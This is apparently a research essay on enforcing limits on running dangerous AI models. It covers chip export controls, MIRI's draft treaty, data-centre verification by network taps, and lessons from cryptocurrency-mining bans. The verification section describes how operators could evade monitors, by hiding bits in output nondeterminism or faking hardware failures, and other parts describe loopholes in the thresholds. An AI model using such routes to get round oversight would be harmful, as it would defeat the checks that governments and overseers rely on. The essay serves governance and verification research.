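Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, to fit within American export limits that depend largely on arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it has more memory (96 gigabytes) and more memory bandwidth (4 terabytes a second), so it can be better than an H100 at generating text one token at a time, which is limited mainly by how fast the chip can read its memory.

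American policy on these chips has changed repeatedly. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year it approved the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has 141 gigabytes of memory. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

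Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began admitting H200s case by case in August, but most of each Chinese company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

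Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in one quarter, before announcing on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). At $30,000 a chip, that is at most 80,000 chips, enough to run 80,000 copies of an AI that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 800,000 copies at Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s.

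The day before Nvidia's announcement, a new American rule extended the controls to rented chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, writes that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran now have to identify their end users. The rule's stated aim, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for companies from those countries to train advanced models. Sellers also need extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule applies to data centres that provide "significant computing power", according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), so a customer renting a few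 servers may not be covered.

Export controls can slow the growth of a whole country's running capacity, but they are much worse at stopping one group from getting 1,000 chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, about 400 times the price of 1,000 H100s. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in November 2026 Malaysia was still trying to find out whether chips had left the country.

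### Checking where a chip is

A location check could expose smuggling sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the check from several servers narrows down the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't easily make it seem closer.

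Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. H100s already have a protected area that could hold the key. Tang reports that bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, but none has become law.

A chip in an approved country passes this check whatever it is running. Some researchers have proposed chips that count their own operations and need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. In one design, a chip whose licence runs out falls to 1% of its normal speed, so 1,000 such H100s could run only as many copies of an AI as ten normal ones. This would limit running directly, however the AI was trained. But by the estimate Ansari uses, chip companies need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counting from April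 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest and possibly 2034. Chips sold before the features are ready would not have this limit.

### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal combines several of these instruments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would halt work towards superintelligence until people can do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and other countries would join. A technical body would run the inspections.

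| Limit | What happens above it | The authors' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility | Few individuals own this much, and smaller clusters are even harder to find |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval | Models below this have seemed harmless, and hobbyists won't cross it by accident |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of models that predate the treaty | Nobody can recall published models, but a treaty can limit how much people change them |
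| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | It is slightly below the near-leading models of August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |

Governments would have 120 days to locate these clusters and move them into declared facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links between machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Governments would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A company could keep its data centre and chips but would have to let inspectors in. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to their final site.

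For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run on site, and the run could use only methods from an approved list.

The limit on unregistered hardware makes the limit on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden one would take years. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the sensible response is to brake.

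### How the agreement tells running from training

Running existing models would stay legal, so inspectors need to know that a data centre full of chips isn't secretly training a new one. One method is to fit slow network cables. Two sites training the complaints model exchange 200 gigabytes after every round, which would take 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit a second. The same link would barely slow a copy that is answering complaints.

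Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power and heat, and re-run some of the work the operator says it did. The operator would have to turn off the chips if inspectors couldn't verify what they were doing.

Slow cables will work less well as developers learn to train over ordinary internet connections. The draft deals with this by restricting research. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists the restricted areas, which include distributed training, more efficient AI chips, and methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for superintelligence.

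Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. They want a halt before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would have to control inference too, with measures more invasive than those in their draft.

### If 10^22 FLOP is enough

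If someone discovered how to train a dangerous brain-like AI with less than 10^22 FLOP, they could do it in a week on 16 H100s, in an ordinary office, without asking for approval. Byrnes guesses that training would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would formally require approval, but the same unmonitored chips could do it in two weeks.

The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, or for longer if neither the United States nor China objected. But a limit of 10^20 FLOP would apply to anyone with a good gaming PC, since one RTX 4090 can perform that much computation in about two weeks.

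The restrictions on research would then be the main barrier to the first copy, and they depend on knowing whom to watch. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance today's methods. A list of those people might not include a neuroscientist who works out how the cortex learns. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust if a method needing far less computing power succeeded.

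The 16-chip rule holds up best because it applies regardless of how the AI was made. Even at Byrnes's figure, an unregistered site could run at most 158 copies, so running 10,000 would take about 63 sites. Operating those sites together would break the treaty, but someone would still have to find them.

The rule counts only arithmetic speed, which leaves a gap that matters more for running AI than for training it. By that measure 107 H20s are equal to 16 H100s, so their owner wouldn't have to register them. But the H20s have 10 terabytes of memory, enough to hold six copies of Kimi K3's parameters, while 16 H100s can't hold one. Scher and colleagues chose arithmetic speed because they think it matters most in training. A limit designed for running AI would have to count memory and bandwidth as well.

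Inside declared facilities, slow cables would no longer help, since the dangerous activity would be running copies, which would be permitted. The draft's training limits could still restrict running, however, because it defines a training run as any process that uses learning methods to optimise an AI's parameters. A brain-like AI that kept learning on the job would always be in training by this definition. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one copy would reach 10^22 FLOP after 116 days, and 100 copies that pooled their learning would reach it in little more than a day. The draft doesn't discuss this case, and an operator could avoid the limits by freezing the parameters.

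### Checking one request in a data centre

To control dangerous uses of a finished AI, inspectors have to learn what the chips in a declared facility compute, but the operator won't want a rival government to read its customers' messages or copy its model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a way to check the computation without exposing the messages or the model.

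It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the data. If the operator gives an inspector the hash of a file, it can't swap the file later without the inspector finding out.

Suppose the company with the complaints model runs it in a monitored data centre. One check would go like this:

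1. A customer's complaint arrives and the model's reply goes out. A device on the cable, called a network tap, copies all the traffic in both directions and calculates hashes of it.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter in the cable gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator keeps the original data, along with a list of what each group of hashes contains.
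4. Weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, including the ones for this complaint.
5. The operator loads the original complaint and reply into isolated computers inside its own facility. Each side supplies computers that it trusts. They hash the data again and compare the results with the hashes the inspector already has.
6. The computers run the same model on the same complaint, with the same settings, and check that it gives the same reply.
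7. Software checks whether this was an approved model doing a permitted job. If both sides' computers agree that it was, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

The operator fails the check if it can't produce data that match the hashes. But if a reply comes out differently, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate.

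Inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only one in 10,000 is false, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000.

Work that never appears in the records is the harder problem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a tap makes it harder for an operator to get the results of secret work out of the building, but doesn't prevent the work itself. Re-running a model doesn't always give the same output, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator can use these to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that could add up to 40 megabits a second.

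A token takes at most about 17 bits to write down, so the hidden channel could carry everything that 235,000 secret copies write at 10 tokens a second each. The operator would run out of spare chips long before it filled the channel. Software that always gives exactly the same output for the same input would remove most of this capacity, and DeepSeek has published some that it uses for a leading model. Even then, an operator could send a little information by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly a sentence. That is far too little to sell the work of a million copies, but it could be enough to send the answer to one important question.

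### Cost and readiness

Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a typical data-centre link carries, but other engineers have built related devices that are fast enough.

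The working draft's target is for the full system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 1,000 H100s, 1% is $300,000. These percentages are goals rather than estimates from experience, and small sites would probably pay proportionally more because they need guards and inspections too.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The team thought engineers might build and install devices outside the chips, such as network taps, within months. This is much sooner than Ansari's timetable for new chips because taps work with existing hardware. But Harack and colleagues say many questions about the cost and difficulty of a large rollout are still open. Their plan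 also requires a neutral data centre that rival governments build and guard together, and negotiating the arrangement could take longer than building the centre.

Re-running a request also doesn't settle whether it was dangerous. A question about growing cells may come from a student or from someone planning an attack. According to the working draft, the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work. This violation also matters most once dangerous AI is cheap to train.

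### Lawful users, gaming cards and states outside

Rules on running AI models affect far more people than rules on training, since few companies train leading models and more than a billion people use them. The direct cost might be small. If verification added 1% to the rent for a copy of Kimi K3, which is $0.38 an hour, the increase would be less than half a cent an hour. Researchers with their own machines would lose more. MIRI says 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, so a lab with slightly more might have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, because many researchers already rent chips that way. A cap on the number of copies would be a much greater burden than monitoring, because it would stop people from doing useful work.

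Gaming cards are a more serious problem for the plan. The draft treaty counts any hardware that can run AI, so a warehouse with a few hundred RTX 4090s would have to register, but someone with 50 would not, nor would 10,000 people with one each. Under the treaty, governments would make a reasonable effort to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which leaves out ordinary purchases of gaming cards. Harack and colleagues think an agreement might have to regulate the most powerful cards or limit their AI abilities in the hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. If running one copy of an AI takes 10^14 FLOP/s, their position leaves a large part of the world's running capacity unregulated.

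Some states would also refuse to join. Under the draft, members would stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking machines, and could add sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that the nuclear treaty used as a model for the draft did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet. The dispute over H200s gives little reason to expect it soon, since the two countries that would have to lead the coalition can't agree on which chips one may sell to the other.

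Threats against outsiders work best when the target is large. A government can cut off supplies to a data centre with 100,000 chips, or bomb it. If 16 chips in an office are enough, the government first has to find the office, and the host country may not know where it is either.

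## What bans on cryptocurrency mining show about policing scattered computers

Authorities have some experience searching for banned computers in ordinary buildings. Since 2021, China, Kosovo, Kuwait and Algeria have outlawed cryptocurrency mining, and Russia has banned it in a growing number of regions. Most of these governments wanted to save electricity. Nobody has yet tried to stop people from running an AI in a home or office, so these bans are the closest thing to a test of premise 5, that authorities can act on what they see.

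### How mining works and why it leaves traces

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, is a ledger of payments that computers around the world keep jointly. To add the next batch of payments, a computer attaches a guessed number to the batch and calculates a hash of the two. If the hash is low enough, the computer's owner wins new bitcoins; otherwise, the computer guesses again. People who run computers for this purpose are called miners, and their hashrate is the number of guesses they make per second. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts the world's hashrate in mid-2026 at about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 9.4 × 10^20 guesses per second.

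Most miners use machines that can only do this calculation. A recent model draws about 3.5 kilowatts, as much as five H100s, and its owner normally runs it day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which loud fans blow away.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that someone wins about every ten minutes. Anyone can estimate the world's hashrate from the difficulty and the time between wins. If a ban shuts down a third of the world's miners, the drop is visible within days, although the ledger doesn't show where the machines are. No such measure exists for AI, so a government that banned unregistered copies would find it much harder to tell whether the ban was working.

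### China's ban of 2021

China's share of the world's hashrate was already falling when the government banned mining in June 2021. It dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). The official reasons for the ban were financial stability and energy conservation (DW, 2025, *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining*). China also told banks to stop handling cryptocurrency transactions, and mining worldwide fell by 38% (The Ghana Report, *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*). In October 2021, Mathis wrote in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining in China.

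Seven months later, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that about a fifth of the world's mining was in China. The table combines the centre's estimates with newer ones from Luxor, which sells hardware and services to miners. The hashrates for April 2021 are rough because they are based on the centre's world totals for nearby months.

| Date | China's share | China's hashrate (EH/s) | World hashrate (EH/s) |
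|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | 70–90 | 150–200 |
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 188 |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | 1,030 |
| Early 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | 1,066 |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 940 |

The zero is almost certainly wrong, because of how the centre locates miners. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' guesses and shares out the winnings. A pool can usually tell which country its members are in from their IP addresses. The centre's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools send the centre totals for each country. These pools account for 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the centre assumes that all other miners are spread across countries in the same way. Pools that began in China dominate the sample, which may have exaggerated China's share in the early years.

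A miner can also connect through a server in another country and appear to be there. The centre's map gave Germany 3.1% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either. After the ban, many Chinese miners probably hid this way and kept their machines running. Nobody could have built secret sites for 30 EH/s in the month between the second and third rows of the table. The centre thinks these miners later grew more confident and went back to connecting through servers inside China, which are faster and so lose them less money.

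The last three rows aren't strictly comparable with the others. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, Luxor combines pool data with sales of mining machines and data on the software that controls them. Part of the apparent fall from 21% to 12% may therefore come from the change of method.

Shares can also mislead when the worldwide total is growing. China's share is about a quarter of what it was just before the ban, yet its miners now make more guesses per second than they did then. They don't necessarily use more electricity, because newer machines make many more guesses per kilowatt-hour. If all of China's mining machines are like typical recent models, which draw 3.5 kilowatts and make 2 × 10^14 guesses a second, there are about 575,000 of them, drawing 2 gigawatts in total. The same power could run 2 million H100s at 1 kilowatt each.

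Five years after a state as powerful as China banned cryptocurrency mining, miners there may still be using gigawatts of electricity. China may not have enforced the ban as hard as it could, but if it did, this is alarming for anyone who hopes to police AI. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang, long one of the main mining regions, in October 2025. Philpot attributes the decline in mining in China since then partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, which suggests that local authorities could have found many of the miners earlier.

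### Bans meant to protect the power grid

In Kosovo, coal-fired power stations broke down in the winter of 2021–22, and the country had to import about 40% of its energy. On 31 December 2021, during a 60-day state of emergency, the government announced a ban on cryptocurrency mining (Fortune, 2022). It told all law enforcement agencies to help stop it (Reuters, *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to save electricity*, 2022). RFE/RL reported that police had seized nearly 430 machines by 12 January, including 272 in one northern municipality. Many people in the mostly Serb north refuse to pay Kosovo for electricity. These figures don't show how many miners carried on after the ban.

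In April 2025, Kuwaiti security forces raided homes in Al-Wafrah, in the far south, where miners were using about 100 houses, some of which consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. Within days, the electricity ministry reported that consumption in the area had fallen by 55% (Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025)). That figure covers one district for a very short time, so it doesn't rule out that the miners moved or started again later. The interior ministry called mining illegal, but the legal basis was weak because Kuwait had no law specifically about mining, only an earlier circular from regulators that Blockworks' *‘Cheapest country to mine bitcoin’ just banned the practice altogether* describes.

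Algerian police could hardly use the country's 2018 ban on cryptocurrencies against miners. The ban didn't mention mining or set specific penalties, and Law 25-10 of July 2025 closed those gaps, according to AlgeriaTech. The government was mainly concerned about money leaving the country, not electricity. The new law makes prosecution easier, but that isn't yet evidence that miners have stopped.

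Russia allows mining in most of the country. In 2024 it introduced a register of miners and rules on their access to electricity (OSW, a research institute in Warsaw). On 1 January 2025 it banned mining until March 2031 in six North Caucasus republics and in occupied parts of Ukraine, with seasonal bans in parts of Siberia (Meduza's *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in the Caucasus and occupied Ukraine* (2024)). In April it extended the ban in southern Irkutsk, a Siberian region with cheap power, to the whole year. The governor said the winter ban had freed 320 megawatts (The Moscow Times' *Irkutsk Bans Cryptocurrency Mining in Region’s South Until 2031* (2025)), but he had asked for the extension, so he had a reason to present the first ban as a success.

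Prime's *Data centres' electricity use in Siberia falls by 3.6 billion kWh* (2026) later reported, in September, that data centres in Siberia had also used 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours less electricity over 12 months, an average reduction of about 410 megawatts. The bans may have caused some of this, but the price of bitcoin also halved between October 2025 and mid-2026, and owners of older machines worldwide switched them off because they were losing money.

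Mining in Russia as a whole hasn't fallen. Luxor estimates it at 160 EH/s in late 2025 and 162 EH/s in mid-2026, while the world total dropped by about 9%. The number of mining farms in Russia grew by 8% between late July and September 2026, with the fastest growth in Krasnodar, in the south (Sergeeva, *Number of mining farms in Russia up 8%*, 2026). Krasnodar was not among the regions with bans that Interfax listed in August (*Russian govt to introduce ban on cryptocurrency mining in Moscow region*, 2026). Prosecutors in Irkutsk say their region still attracts miners despite its bans (SIA, *Irkutsk region remains attractive to miners despite bans*, 2026).

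The newest Russian ban began on 15 August 2026 and covers Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk until the end of 2032. An energy official had estimated that miners on Moscow's grid were using 1 gigawatt. Two months into the ban, the national grid operator said it couldn't yet judge the effect because Moscow's power system is large and the statistics arrive late (Prime's *Grid operator assesses effect of the cryptocurrency mining ban* (2026)). On a big enough grid, even a gigawatt of scattered demand, enough for about a million H100s, can take months to show up in the totals.

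### Governments that mine

Some governments have an interest in the activity they restrict. Luxor's estimate of Venezuela's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the spring of 2026, even though the government reaffirmed its total ban on 7 May. Philpot cites a Venezuela specialist who says the state does most of the mining there. Police raid private miners who use the residential grid, while the state mines with power that the grid can't deliver to customers.

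Cryptonews describes cryptocurrency mining in Iran as largely illegal, but Philpot calls the industry state-linked and says Iran used it to turn subsidised energy into money despite sanctions. The Cambridge centre's figures show Iran's hashrate falling from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, though miners hiding their location could explain some of this apparent collapse. Luxor put the hashrate at around 8 EH/s by late 2025. It fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli air strikes in February 2026 damaged Iran's energy infrastructure, and it was still at that level in mid-2026. This was a bigger lasting fall than followed any ban in these data, but no regulator would accept such damage just to catch miners.

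These cases give reason for caution about premise 5 when it is applied to AI. A state can enforce a strict ban on everyone else and still break an international agreement by running copies itself.

### How small a site the authorities can find

Outsiders with satellite images can reliably find AI sites only above about 10,000 H100s, which draw at least 10 megawatts. Power companies have found cryptocurrency mines that draw far less. In October 2026, police and electricity workers in Dagestan, a North Caucasus republic, found 21 machines drawing 74 kilowatts in a utility wagon (Solovyova (2026), in *Mining farm found in Dagestan*). The same power could run about 74 H100s, or 740 copies of an AI at Byrnes's figure of 10 per H100. A few days earlier, a raid in a nearby village had turned up 140 machines drawing 490 kilowatts. Seregina (2026), in *Mining farm with 140 machines found in Dagestan*,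 reports that the head of the local power company asked residents to look out for constant noise, large numbers of fans and a lot of heat.

These finds aren't rare. From January to mid-November 2026, the North Caucasus power company stopped 83 mining farms from using unmetered electricity, 61 of them in Dagestan (RIA Dagestan, *61 cases of electricity theft by miners stopped in Dagestan*, 2026). In Malaysia, where mining itself is legal, the national power company has identified 13,827 sites where it suspects miners of stealing electricity. It estimates that this kind of theft cost it more than $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025, or about $72,000 per suspected site. A Malaysian telecoms expert told DW that the true loss is probably higher, because the figure excludes undiscovered sites.

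That omission also matters for AI, because a limit on the capacity to run AI works only if authorities can find almost every site above some size. The raids show that they can find a 74-kilowatt site, but not how many sites of that size they miss.

Most of these miners were also caught because they stole electricity. A power company can compare the electricity it sends down a line with the amount its customers pay for, and search where the two differ. An attacker with 16 H100s would use about 16 kilowatts, which would cost only $31 a day at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the attacker would have no reason to steal.

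### One copy can be worth running alone

Miners steal electricity because it makes up 70% to 80% of their running costs, according to SIA's *The era of home mining is over* (2026). In mid-2026 a miner earned a little over $30 a day for every 10^15 guesses per second. A 3.5-kilowatt machine making a fifth as many guesses earned about $6.40 a day and used 84 kilowatt-hours, so it lost money if electricity cost more than about 7.6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Miners therefore need very cheap power and many machines, which they can seldom afford to leave switched off.

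A human-equivalent copy that needs one H100 and does work worth $50 an hour earns about $50 per kilowatt-hour, more than 600 times as much as the mining machine. Its owner could pay full price for electricity or run a diesel generator, and the cost would be tiny compared with those earnings. Higher electricity prices and the loss of subsidies put many miners out of business, but they would do almost nothing to stop this owner. If a copy needs 300 H100s, it earns only about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is closer to what the mining machine earns and far too little to cover the cost of the chips.

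Mining has sometimes been more profitable. During Kosovo's energy crisis, a miner with 40 graphics cards told Reuters (2022) that they paid about €170 a month for electricity and made a profit of about €2,400. If electricity had cost ten times as much, the miner would still have made about €870 a month. Raids were probably the only way to stop miners like this one, and much the same would be true of small AI operators.

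An attacker may not care about earnings. One mining machine wins a tiny fraction of the world's bitcoins, but a single copy of an AI model might be able to break into a company's network or plan the release of a virus. It could also finish in a week and then shut down, so the constant electricity demand that exposes a mine would last only that long.

### Moving abroad

When China banned mining, much of the industry left. The United States' share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% by the end of August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. World hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, had almost returned to its old level by 21 December and set a record of 248 EH/s the following February. The ban had little lasting effect on the total amount of mining, even if it closed most of the large sites in China.

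A cryptocurrency mine that moves from China to Texas stops drawing power from the Chinese grid, but a safety regulator gains nothing when a dangerous AI moves, because the AI can do the same harm from Texas. Moving is also much easier for an AI. Miners had to ship their machines, but the 1.56-terabyte file for Kimi K3.1 Pro takes three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and its owner can rent chips at the other end remotely.

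A worldwide limit on running AI would remove these refuges if every country with enough hardware enforced it. No one has tried a worldwide ban on mining, so the record doesn't show how well one would work. The Chinese figures might even overstate its effect, because miners who wanted to obey the law could move to a country where mining was legal. Under a worldwide ban they would have had to quit or hide, and some would surely have hidden.

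Bitcoin also rewards the miners who survive a ban. The network pays out new coins at roughly the same rate however many people compete for them, so after 38% of the world's hashrate disappeared, each remaining machine earned about 1.6 times as much once the difficulty had adjusted. A limit on AI could have a milder version of this effect. If the limit made copies scarce, people who ran them illegally could charge more for the work the copies did. Scarcity wouldn't increase the rewards for someone who wants to use the copies for an attack.

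### Machines with other uses

Police who find a shed full of mining machines in a country that bans mining know what the machines are for. Graphics cards are more ambiguous, because people also use them for games, film editing and science. *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (Prishtina Insight, 2022) reports that Kosovo's police stopped a vehicle and seized 116 graphics cards and 17 processor boards, which could have belonged to a miner or a computer shop.

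Data-centre chips such as the H100 fall between the two, since universities and ordinary companies own them too. A register would let police treat an unregistered cluster as illegal without proving what it had been computing. The register would help much less if one gaming card can run a copy.

Mines and AI data centres may also become harder to tell apart. Philpot reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and that some are converting their sites. Both kinds of site need a lot of power and cooling. A mine can switch off within moments when the grid runs short, but a Luxor executive says AI sites can't yet do this. An inspector could use this difference as a clue, although an owner posing as a miner could pause the AI copies whenever the grid ran short.

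### How much of an activity a ban has to stop

Suppose a ban stops 80% of the mining on Moscow's grid, freeing 800 megawatts. The energy ministry can reasonably call that a success. Whether an 80% reduction would be enough for AI depends on how many copies of a system it takes to cause serious harm.

A ban that stops most groups is not enough if a few copies of a dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe. If 100 groups each independently had a 5% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. A ban that stopped 80 of them would still leave a 64% chance, and getting below 10% would mean stopping 98. Available estimates suggest that no mining ban has come close to that rate for long.

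The same 80% matters much more if the harm takes 10,000 copies working together. A group that loses 80% of its hardware to raids can run only 2,000 copies and has to rebuild before it can carry out its plan. Mining bans have also been best at closing larger sites.

Governments might enforce a limit on AI more strictly than they have enforced bans on mining. Illegal miners cause blackouts and unpaid bills, and few states would search every warehouse to prevent those. Governments might do so to prevent a pandemic, with more inspectors and heavier penalties. But the searches would have to begin before a catastrophe, when people would be less willing to accept them. Kosovo banned mining and Kuwait raided miners only after electricity shortages had begun.
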